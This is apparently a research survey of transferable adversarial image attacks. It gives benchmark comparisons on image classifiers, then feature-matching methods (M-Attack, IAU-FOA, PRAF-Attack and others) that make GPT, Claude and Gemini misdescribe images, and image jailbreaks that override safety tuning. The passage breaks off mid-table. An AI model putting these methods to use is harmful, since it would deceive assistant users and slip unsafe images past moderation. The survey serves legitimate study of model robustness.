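In 2019, Huang and colleagues compared the Intermediate Level Attack, run for 10 steps in each of its two stages, with main baselines that ran an output-level attack for 20 steps. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.015, about 4/255. The table shows error rates for three target models with ResNet18 as the surrogate, first for the output-level attack alone and then for the Intermediate Level Attack built on it. Without an attack, the three models misclassify about 5% of images.

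| Output-level attack | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 55.6% → 72.5% | 54.2% → 72.3% | 41.4% → 64.2% |
| The same with momentum | 66.2% → 69.4% | 64.9% → 69.6% | 54.9% → 62.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 14.6% → 58.3% | 15.6% → 58.3% | 9.4% → 42.7% |

How much the Intermediate Level Attack improves transfer depends mostly on how weak the starting attack was. The improvement is 33 to 44 percentage points over the Carlini-Wagner attack, which hardly transfers, 17 to 23 points over the basic attack, and only 3 to 7 points over the attack with momentum. The Intermediate Level Attack improved on every baseline, and the best results in the table came from adding it to the basic attack without momentum.

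Huang and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255). They compared their method with two attacks designed to transfer, the hybrid by Zhou and colleagues and an output-level attack usually called DI. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one view of the image. Against Inception-v4, the hybrid caused errors on 78.5% of images and DI on 49.8%. Adding the Intermediate Level Attack raised these figures to 83.7% and 73.3%.

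Researchers can make a feature-level attack look better than it is by using the target models to choose its layer, which a real attacker couldn't do. That doesn't explain the main result here, because on CIFAR-10, with the momentum attack as the starting point, choosing the layer this way would have gained at most 1.3 points over the rule that uses only the surrogate.

### Feature-level attacks under one protocol

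Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 transfer attacks and ordinary PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all were untargeted, and the budget was 16/255. The momentum attacks ran for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50, after the team checked how many steps each kind needed. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks. The vision transformer, ViT, mislabels 5.3% of the images without an attack, and the other three targets mislabel none.

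| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Output-level* | | | | |
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Momentum | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI (resizing and padding) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| Slightly robust surrogate | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| *Feature-level or hybrid* | | | | |
| Distance to another image's features | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
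| Hybrid by Zhou and colleagues | 77.0% | 77.6% | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 94.5% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| Neuron Attribution-based | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| Feature Importance-aware | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |

The feature-level attacks differ more from one another than the two groups differ from each other. The two that weight features by importance transfer far better than PGD and momentum, especially against the harder targets. The attack that moves an image's features toward those of another image is worse than PGD on two targets and about equal on a third. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a classification loss. Inkawhich and colleagues also designed it for targeted attacks, so a test that counts any wrong label as a success does not measure its intended use.

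DI does slightly better than the importance attacks on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where nearly every attack succeeds, and much worse on Inception-v3 and ViT. When the perturbation budget is halved to 8/255, DI's lead on the first two grows to at least seven points, and the importance attacks still lead on the other two, but by less. An attack with an ordinary classification loss matches the importance attacks if the surrogate has had some adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial images. The "slightly robust" surrogate in the table was trained this way with very small perturbations.

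These results also reverse one of the 2019 comparisons. The hybrid by Zhou and colleagues caused almost 30 points more errors than DI in that comparison, but in the newer tests DI beat it on all four targets, by 9 to 22 points. The two studies used different surrogates, numbers of steps and implementations, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Huang and colleagues had to write their own version of the hybrid because no code was public.

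### When the output-level baseline improves

An attacker can combine momentum, resizing and noise in the same attack, so a feature-level loss is only worth adding if it improves an attack that already uses them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* with a benchmark called TA-Bench. They used ten surrogates, including convolutional networks and transformers, with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

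They first searched for the best combination of output-level techniques. The winner adds random noise to the image at each step, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It processes only one altered copy per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than the basic attack. Li and colleagues then added each feature-level loss to both the basic and the improved attack. They tuned the settings on separate images against the ten original classifiers and also tested the attacks on 15 classifiers that had played no part in the tuning. These are the average error rates for those 15:

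| Loss | Added to the basic attack | Added to the improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (output-level only) | 6.6% | 47.4% |
| Feature distance (Naseer and colleagues) | 6.8% | 32.4% |
| Hybrid by Zhou and colleagues | 6.8% | 37.9% |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 14.4% | 47.4% |
| Its regression version | 15.3% | 47.0% |
| Feature Importance-aware | 16.5% | 37.1% |
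| Neuron Attribution-based | 20.7% | 46.5% |

In the first column, the best feature-level loss triples the error rate. In the second, no feature-level loss helps, and several make the attack considerably weaker. Switching from the basic to the improved output-level attack adds about 41 points, far more than any change of loss.

One plausible explanation is that augmentation and feature-level losses both make an attack depend less on details of the surrogate, so an attacker who has used one may gain little from the other. This would explain why the Intermediate Level Attack adds nothing to the improved attack, but not why the Feature Importance-aware Attack makes it ten points worse.

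Feature-level losses did somewhat better at 16/255. On the original ten classifiers, the improved attack alone caused errors on 77.3% of images, and adding the Intermediate Level Attack raised this to 82.3%. It helped with eight of the ten surrogates, but not with ResNet-50, which the other benchmarks mostly use, and it weakened the attack with a Swin transformer. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack made almost no difference on average, and the Feature Importance-aware Attack again made the results worse.

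Li and colleagues also tried limiting the total squared change over the whole image instead of the change to each pixel value. Under that limit, the Intermediate Level Attack lowered the improved attack's average error rate from 44.5% to 40.3%.

Refining the surrogate worked better than using an importance loss. Against the original classifiers at 8/255, the improved attack from ResNet-50 succeeded 64.3% of the time. Either importance loss lowered this to about 62%. Success rose to 72.9% when the attacker fine-tuned ResNet-50 to sample many slightly different versions of it, and to 68.0% when the attacker sent more of the gradient through the network's skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers. Neither refinement requires a loss on the features.

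### Why the same attack can score 13% or 62%

A 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reports much lower success rates for the older feature-level attacks than Zhao and colleagues do. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Against a vision transformer, the Feature Importance-aware Attack succeeded on 61.8% of images in Zhao and colleagues' study and 12.6% in the benchmark. The momentum attack succeeded on 31.4% and 14.5% respectively, so the ranking of the two attacks is reversed in the benchmark.

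The number of steps probably accounts for part of this. The 2026 benchmark used ten steps for all its untargeted iterative attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within about ten steps and can get worse after that, while the other kinds of attack need longer, so a ten-step limit suits momentum attacks better than most feature-level attacks. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because some newer feature-level attacks did well within it. The studies may also have differed in their choice of layer and other settings.

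Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks use different amounts of computation. Many augmentation attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, and more copies nearly always help. Zhao and colleagues tested variance tuning, an attack that averages over noisy copies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. It succeeded 68.6% of the time with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy, but DI reached 76.5% when it also used 20. Li and colleagues similarly found that simple baselines with the same computation and augmentation outperformed variance tuning and two other attacks that average many gradients per step.

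The importance attacks are less open to this criticism. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the Feature Importance-aware Attack computed its weights from 30 masked copies and then took 50 steps, or about 80 gradient computations per image. DI used five copies at each of 50 steps, or 250 computations, and still did worse on Inception-v3 and ViT.

Zhao and colleagues used a middle layer for the feature-level attacks because attacks on that layer transferred best in their own tests. This choice slightly favors these attacks, although earlier studies of ResNets had also pointed to middle layers. The last layer did much worse. TA-Bench avoids this bias on its 15 additional classifiers, which were not used for tuning. Feature-level losses still improve on the basic attack there, but by less than on the classifiers used for tuning.

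Researchers also often skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier would apply. In one test by Li and colleagues, applying each target's normal preprocessing raised average accuracy after a basic attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. The published success rates for the two importance attacks may therefore be slightly high, because those experiments resized images to the target's input size without reproducing its full preprocessing.

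An equal perturbation budget doesn't guarantee equally visible changes, because two attacks can both respect a limit of 16/255 while one changes far more pixels by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues measured the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, and their figures imply that the Feature Importance-aware Attack makes a change about 40% larger than DI does. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using more of the budget. The Intermediate Level Attack's weak result under a limit on total change fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

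### The 2026 ranking

The best feature-level attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* are far stronger than those of 2019 to 2022. The strongest is the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, which collects weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary attack and treats features that support the correct class differently from those that count against it. Pixel2Feature is close behind. It perturbs features directly, using their importance as a guide, and then looks for pixels that would produce the perturbed features.

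The comparison below averages the benchmark's success rates over the seven undefended target classifiers. It leaves out ResNet-50 because that is the surrogate, and success on it isn't transfer.

| Attack | Kind | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Output-level baseline | 34.3% |
| Intermediate Level Attack | Feature-level | 38.1% |
| Feature Importance-aware | Feature-level | 39.4% |
| DI | Input augmentation | 50.9% |
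| Blackbox Feature-driven | Feature-level | 80.7% |
| Best advanced gradient method | Output-level | 86.7% |
| Best surrogate refinement | Output-level | 88.2% |
| Best input augmentation | Output-level | 96.5% |

The best gradient method searches for adversarial images that remain effective when their pixels change slightly. The best augmentation attack accumulates gradients over many copies of an image, altered by random transformations and perturbations. Its lead over the feature-level attacks is partly due to the extra computation these copies require, since the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the computation per step.

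The benchmark's ensembles, which attack several surrogates at once, include all four of its convolutional networks, so they can be compared with single-surrogate attacks only on its four transformer targets. On these transformers, a plain ensemble of the four convolutional networks averaged 54.4%, compared with 24.7% for the Feature Importance-aware Attack from ResNet-50 alone. The newer Blackbox Feature-driven Attack reached 73.5% from the same surrogate, slightly ahead of the best ensemble method at 71.0%. The benchmark doesn't combine attacks of different kinds, so its results don't show whether the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack would improve an ensemble or a well-augmented attack.

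### Transformers and adversarially trained classifiers

The gap between convolutional and transformer targets also appears in the 2026 benchmark. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against the convolutional VGG-16 and 52.7% against ViT. The best augmentation attack dropped much less, from 98.8% to 90.6%, so the difference in architecture does not set a fixed limit on transfer.

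Attacks usually transfer better from a transformer than from a convolutional network. Using the basic attack and the Neuron Attribution-based loss at 8/255, Li and colleagues found an average error rate of 35.0% with ViT-B as the surrogate and 29.7% with ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, did slightly better than either, at 36.1%. Three transformers with identical architectures but different training also differed considerably as surrogates, so architecture alone is a poor guide to which surrogate will work.

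Feature-level losses add almost no errors against adversarially trained classifiers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one such classifier misclassified 22.2% of the images without any attack. Its error rate was 22.1% under PGD, 22.6% under the Intermediate Level Attack, and 25.1% under the Feature Importance-aware Attack. Reporting only the last figure as a 25% "success rate" would be misleading, because about 22 of those percentage points are the classifier's ordinary errors.

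An attacker gains much more from using an adversarially trained surrogate. An output-level attack from one trained on larger perturbations reached 62.0% against the same target. Li and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect on three newer adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255. The improved attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 caused errors on 5.8% of images, and on 5.8% or 5.9% with the Neuron Attribution-based loss added. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and no feature-level loss, the error rate was 13.6%.

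### Targeted attacks

There is much less evidence on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor TA-Bench compared feature-level attacks on this goal. The early ImageNet tests by Inkawhich and colleagues showed that causing a chosen error is much harder than causing any error.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) offers a way to see where a targeted attack fails. It measures how strongly the features at each layer l point to the target class before and after the attack:

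disruption at layer l = p(target | f_l(x + δ)) − p(target | f_l(x))

If the probability of "cat" estimated from a layer's features for a dog photo is 0.02, and the attack raises it to 0.70, the disruption at that layer is 0.68. The attacks that transferred best caused high disruption throughout the network, not only near the output. Attacks on early layers were very good at causing errors when any wrong label counted, so the best layer to attack may depend on whether the attacker wants a specific wrong label.

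In their 2020 follow-up, Inkawhich and colleagues found that a targeted output-level attack with momentum caused very little disruption anywhere in the target model. Their earlier feature-level attack caused much more, but the final label could still be something else even when intermediate features looked like the target class with almost 100% probability. Adding a classification loss increased disruption in the last three layers they measured. This supports combining feature-level and output-level losses rather than using a feature-level loss alone.

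The targeted tests in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* include one attack, Self-Universality, that adds a feature-similarity term to an output-level loss. The surrogate gave the chosen label to every adversarial image, but VGG-16 did so for only 6.2% and ViT for 0.9%. An output-level attack that learns which image transformations to combine reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. But Self-Universality's feature term makes the features of a crop resemble those of the whole adversarial image rather than those of a picture of the target class, so its low rates are weak evidence about the attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues.

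### The case for feature-level losses

Proponents can fairly answer, with support from the benchmarks, that some feature-level losses are better than others and that poor results for the 2018 distance loss don't count against importance weighting. Zhao and colleagues also found that feature-level attacks ranked in roughly the same order when combined with momentum or DI, so the better losses remain better in these combinations. This is compatible with the TA-Bench results, because one feature-level loss can outperform another even when neither improves on a strong output-level attack.

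Feature-level losses also do well in attacks that train a separate network to generate perturbations. At 8/255, Zhao and colleagues found that a generator trained with a feature-distance loss fooled DenseNet-121 on 93.5% of images, compared with 45.4% for the better of two untargeted generators trained with output-level losses. At 16/255, the two performed almost equally on the convolutional targets, but the output-level generator fooled ViT more often (82.1% compared with 72.5%). The feature-level generator also had the highest average error rate of the generators in TA-Bench, at 47.1%, but the improved output-level attack, which optimizes each image separately, reached 68.9% from the same surrogate. Generators also differ in their design and training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss.

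In these comparisons, a well-chosen feature-level loss makes a basic untargeted attack transfer much better between normally trained classifiers. Output-level attacks that use good augmentation or a better surrogate can match or exceed that improvement, and adding one of the tested feature-level losses to them usually helps little or not at all.

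## Tests that change what commercial assistants see

Attackers can change how a commercial assistant describes an image by optimizing the image on open vision encoders and uploading the result. In the strongest published tests, this works on most images against recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

These attacks rely mainly on feature-level losses because an encoder on its own produces no reply to optimize. The tests therefore compare feature-level attacks almost entirely with one another. They show that feature-level attacks can transfer to closed assistants, but they don't show that output-level attacks would transfer worse.

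### The shared recipe

Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced the basic approach in 2023 with AttackVLM. One version moves an image's features toward those of a target sentence, and another toward those of a picture generated from the sentence. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) credit AttackVLM with first showing that attacks that match image features on encoders such as CLIP also work on open assistants, including LLaVA. Also in 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested adversarial images on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They used several surrogate models and optimized over altered copies of each image.

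AttackVLM and the Bard attack almost always failed on recent closed models. Yuan and colleagues retested both with 100 image pairs on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AttackVLM succeeded only once, on GPT-5.2, and the Bard attack never succeeded.

Four later attacks do much better:

- M-Attack (2025) matches random crops of the adversarial image to the target image.
- FOA-Attack (2025) also matches groups of patches.
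- M-Attack-v2 (2026) uses many crops at each step to make the gradient less noisy.
- MPCAttack (2026) combines encoders that learned in different ways. Besides CLIP, it uses DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, and the open assistant InternVL3.

All four extend the targeted feature-level attack to several open encoders at once. The attacker changes a source image until its vectors are close to those of a target image in every encoder, then asks the closed assistant to describe the result. In its simplest form, the loss is

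minimize Σ wₘ · (1 − cos(fₘ(x′), fₘ(t)))

where m runs over the encoders, wₘ is the weight of each encoder, and the expression in the outer brackets is the cosine distance. If the cosine is 0.9 for CLIP and 0.3 for DINOv2, and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Most of the remaining improvement is then available on DINOv2. The attacker hopes that an image close to the target in several encoders will also be close to it in the hidden encoder of a commercial assistant.

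### Judging success by captions

Most of these studies score an attack by having the assistant under attack describe the adversarial image and, separately, the target image. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or more counts as a success. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the subject is the same but the perspective differs or details are missing.

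Success rates depend heavily on the pass mark. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its PRAF-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 60.8% of pairs at a pass mark of 0.5, 31.8% at 0.7 and 3.0% at 0.9. So the attack often gets the assistant to name the target's subject but rarely to reproduce its description closely. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, lowering the mark from 0.5 to 0.3 raised M-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 23.4% to 55.4%.

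The main results don't include a no-attack rate, which would show how often the caption of an unaltered source image matches the target by chance. AttackVLM and three other weak attacks give a rough idea of that rate. They scored between 0% and 2% on 11 of the 12 models that Yuan and colleagues tested them on, so chance matches must be rare on those models. But on the open model Gemma 3 27B, the four attacks scored between 9% and 16% and M-Attack scored only 18.9%, so much of M-Attack's apparent success there may be chance.

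Yuan and colleagues also counted how many of the target's keywords appeared in each caption, a measure that doesn't depend on the judge's similarity score. Their attack still outperformed earlier ones in most cases.

The caption tests use harmless prompts such as "Describe this image", so a high success rate is evidence about misperception attacks, not image jailbreaks. A false description can still cause harm. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attack also gets unsafe images past content moderation.

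### Results on recent commercial models

FOA-Attack's successor, IAU-FOA, has the broadest results on recent commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which is designed to match details as well as the general subject. The surrogate encoders produce one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. IAU-FOA matches the summary vectors. It also sorts each image's patch vectors into ten clusters and matches the clusters.

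FOA-Attack matches clusters using optimal transport, which pairs two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It gives every cluster the same weight and must match all of the weight. Suppose that each image has only two clusters. Cluster A of the adversarial image has a similarity of 0.9 to the target's elephant and 0.2 to its grass, while cluster B has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. The best complete matching pairs A with the elephant and B with the grass, so half of the weight goes to a pair with a similarity of only 0.1. Optimizing that pair may exploit accidental similarities that exist only in the surrogate.

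IAU-FOA relaxes the weight requirement for clusters that have no good match. It scales the penalty for departing from a cluster's prescribed weight by that cluster's best similarity, here 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The penalty is three times as high for A as for B, so the attack can more easily leave B out.

IAU-FOA also optimizes over darker, brighter and tinted copies of the image and gives more weight to the encoders where the match is improving fastest. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, plus DINOv2 and a small InternVL3 model.

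Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 image pairs on each assistant with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The source images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and the target images came from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photos. GPT-4o judged the captions, with a pass mark of 0.5. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack used the same surrogates and budget.

| Assistant | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
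|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| *Average of the six* | 53.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
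| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| *Average of the five newer models* | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The older M-Attack and FOA-Attack averaged 34.8% and 39.7% on the first six assistants. The tests on the five newer models took place in August 2026.

The average for the five newer models is probably the better guide to how well IAU-FOA would work on an unfamiliar assistant. Jia and colleagues used the first six models, but not the newer five, to choose three of the attack's settings. They compared success rates, which an attacker could do only by sending those six assistants many images.

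Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The three GPT-5.6 models resisted IAU-FOA better than GPT-5.5 did, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly more vulnerable than Gemini 3.5 Flash. PRAF-Attack succeeded on 92.5% of pairs with GPT-4o and 60.8% with the much newer GPT-5.4. On Claude, however, its success rate rose from 69.2% with version 4.6 to 76.5% with version 4.7.

Extended reasoning offers little protection. Yuan and colleagues tested their own attack, FRA-Attack, on three assistants with and without extended reasoning. With reasoning, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the image misleads the assistant before reasoning begins, so further reasoning builds on the wrong evidence.

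Most of these tests sent images through the companies' APIs, but the attacks can also work on the assistants' public websites. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the browser versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three assistants described an altered photo of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

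None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how well the attacks work on the strongest models now available.

### What intermediate layers add

Wang and colleagues classify M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack as final-layer attacks, and IAU-FOA extends FOA-Attack's patch matching. These attacks are feature-level, but they mostly don't use the encoder's earlier layers, so the success of IAU-FOA is not good evidence for attacking those layers.

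PRAF-Attack adds a loss on earlier layers and chooses those layers without access to the target model. For the unaltered source image, the attacker computes the gradient of each layer's loss and ranks the earlier layers by how closely their gradients agree in direction with the last layer's. PRAF-Attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth, because adjacent layers tend to contain similar information.

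At each chosen layer, the attack matches the summary vector and the 60% of patches already most similar to their counterparts in the target. It begins with a coarse version of the target image and increases the resolution in stages.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes by removing the parts one at a time and testing the attack on 100 pairs. The table shows the result of removing layer selection.

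| Assistant | Full attack | Without layer selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76% | 51% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76% | 60% |
| *Average* | 81.4% | 62.8% |

Removing either of the other parts reduced success much less, to an average of 77.6% without the coarse-to-fine target and 76.2% without the patch filtering. With 100 pairs, the four-point drop on LLaVA could easily be chance, but the 33-point drop on GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance.

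The meaning of the 18.6-point average drop is less clear, because Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the reduced attack omits the earlier layers or uses layers chosen some other way. If it omits them, the drop measures the value of those layers and of the patch matching done in them. Otherwise, the drop measures only the value of choosing the layers well.

Part of the benefit may also come from matching local detail, regardless of layer depth. On four open assistants, PRAF-Attack averaged 86.8% when it matched only summary vectors at the chosen layers and 91.8% when it matched only patches.

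FOA-Attack matches patches at the last layer. When Wang and colleagues gave it the same five surrogates as PRAF-Attack, it averaged 72.5% on six open assistants, compared with 87.7% for PRAF-Attack. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result agrees with the 2023 benchmark of 23 attacks on image classifiers, in which attacks on the last layer transferred much worse than attacks on a middle one.

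Nie and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features by comparing how different layers organize 1,000 captioned photos. Their similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, is high when images close together in one layer are also close together in the other. It works even if the two layers produce vectors of different lengths.

In the largest CLIP surrogate, some late layers before the final one resembled late layers of the open assistant InternVL-3.5 more closely than the two networks' final layers resembled each other. This supports the shared-features hypothesis more directly than success rates can, but the comparison covers only the last five layers of each network and only two target assistants.

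O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues built on this finding, uses a block of late layers. It averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack with the same three CLIP encoders. Its lead over the strongest earlier attack was smaller, at 11.6 points. O-Attack also switches off random parts of the surrogates during optimization and penalizes uneven results across them, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using late layers.

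Researchers disagree about how early in the encoder an attack should compare features. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches features at several depths of the encoder and also compares intermediate image features with text features from the corresponding layers. Nie and colleagues argue that very early layers only add noise to such a comparison, because CLIP has not yet aligned images and text there.

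SGHA-Attack also replaces the single target image with a weighted mixture of generated pictures that fit the target description. This resembles Inkawhich and colleagues' suggestion to aim at the center of many pictures of a class. SGHA-Attack outperformed earlier attacks on both open and commercial assistants, but some of the improvement could come from a better target.

### Attacking through the connector

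An attacker can also place the loss after the encoder, in a connector. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the Q-Former, a connector that condenses an image into 32 vectors. They called the method the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack. "Intermediate" refers to a stage of training, not a layer of the encoder. At this stage the Q-Former has learned to relate images to text but has not yet been fitted to a particular language model.

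Cao and colleagues tried to make commercial assistants misread single details in an image, such as the color of a car, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested 100 images and counted a success when the assistant gave the attacker's false answer. The attack succeeded 24% of the time on GPT and 15% on Gemini, compared with 18% and 8% for the best earlier attack they tested. GPT still answered 87% of unrelated questions about the images correctly, and Gemini answered 91% correctly.

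A variant of the attack tries not to change vectors that are mostly unrelated to the target. It raised accuracy on the unrelated questions to 92% on GPT and 96% on Gemini, but the attack's success rate fell to 22% and 12%. These differences amount to only a few images.

Tests on open assistants suggest that the attack works better when the target has the same type of connector as the surrogate. Cao and colleagues scored captions by their similarity to a target sentence. Their method scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the best earlier attack on three assistants with a Q-Former, but less than 0.02 higher on two versions of LLaVA, which have simpler connectors. The surrogates in these tests had the same vision encoder as the target, an advantage that an attacker may not have against a commercial assistant.

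In addition to matching features, the attack uses a loss based on the probability that the Q-Former's own text component would produce the target sentence. Of the three losses on the Q-Former, this one contributed most. It resembles an output-level loss but doesn't involve the assistant's language model.

### Encoders, augmentation and the budget

The number and variety of surrogate encoders can matter more than any refinement of the loss. FRA-Attack's success rate averaged 60% across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with three CLIP encoders, but fell to 6%, 23% and 14% respectively with only one. Variety also helps older attacks. When Wang and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3 to the three encoders that M-Attack normally uses, M-Attack's average success rate on six open assistants rose from 56.3% to 68.1%.

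Image augmentation contributed about as much to IAU-FOA as its detailed feature matching did. Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured average success on the first six commercial assistants:

| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% |
| Without darker, brighter and tinted copies | 67.5% |
| Without local feature matching | 69.2% |
| With equal weights for all encoders | 80.0% |
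| With every cluster forced to match | 81.2% |

Removing the altered copies reduced performance by 18.0 points, and removing local matching reduced it by 16.3. But the average similarity score fell more without local matching (11.6 points) than without the altered copies (10.8), so neither component is clearly more important. Replacing the altered copies with Admix, an older augmentation method that mixes in other images, gave 81.8%. As in the classifier benchmarks, existing augmentation provides much of the benefit.

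The full attack scores 85.5% here and 75.0% in the main results because these tests used only 100 pairs, which seem to have been easier than the full set. MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on them. Success rates from 100-pair tests are therefore more useful for comparing versions of an attack than for estimating how often it would succeed in general.

FRA-Attack shows that filtering can help attackers too. It matches only features that vary sharply from patch to patch, since the summary vector already captures the broad pattern. It also weakens the fine-grained part of the pixel gradient, which Yuan and colleagues expect to reflect quirks of the surrogate model. Zhou and colleagues' smoothness term for convolutional networks is based on similar reasoning.

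On 1,000 pairs, FRA-Attack beat M-Attack-v2 by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 but by only 3.3 on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues had turned off M-Attack-v2's option to retrieve extra target images, so that attack was not running at full strength.

All these rates also depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. In tests on 100 pairs, FRA-Attack's average rate on three commercial models rose from 4.0% with a budget of 4/255 to 28.3% with 8/255, 60.0% with 16/255 and 80.0% with 32/255. Changes are much easier to see at 32/255.

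The budget may also explain why two studies report different success rates for AdvDiffVLM, which generates the adversarial image with a diffusion model. It succeeded on 27.7% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Jia and colleagues exempted it from the 16/255 budget, but on only 1% when Yuan and colleagues applied the budget to every attack.

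## Large controlled tests of jailbreak transfer

An attacker who has an open assistant's weights can almost always find an image that jailbreaks it. The same image rarely works on a different assistant unless the two are nearly identical. Most of the evidence for this comes from Schaeffer and colleagues' study of more than 40 models, published at ICLR in 2025.

### The first image jailbreaks

Three teams showed in 2023 that optimized images can override safety tuning. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used PGD to make assistants begin their replies with a toxic phrase. They succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The text attacks they tried on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, worked at most 8% of the time. They didn't test the images on other models, and making a model produce a given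 phrase is a narrower goal than making it comply with any request.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, tested whether a single image could jailbreak a model on many different requests. They optimized the image to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, some on subjects the sentences didn't cover. People checked ten replies to each request. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the share of harmful replies from MiniGPT-4 rose from 26.2% to 61.5% for requests to attack a social group, and from 50.1% to 80.0% for requests about violence and crime. The rates were already high without the attack, so MiniGPT-4 was weakly guarded to begin with.

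Qi and colleagues also tested transfer, but they measured toxic language, not compliance. They gave three assistants 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and counted how many continuations an automatic classifier rated as toxic:

| Surrogate model | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
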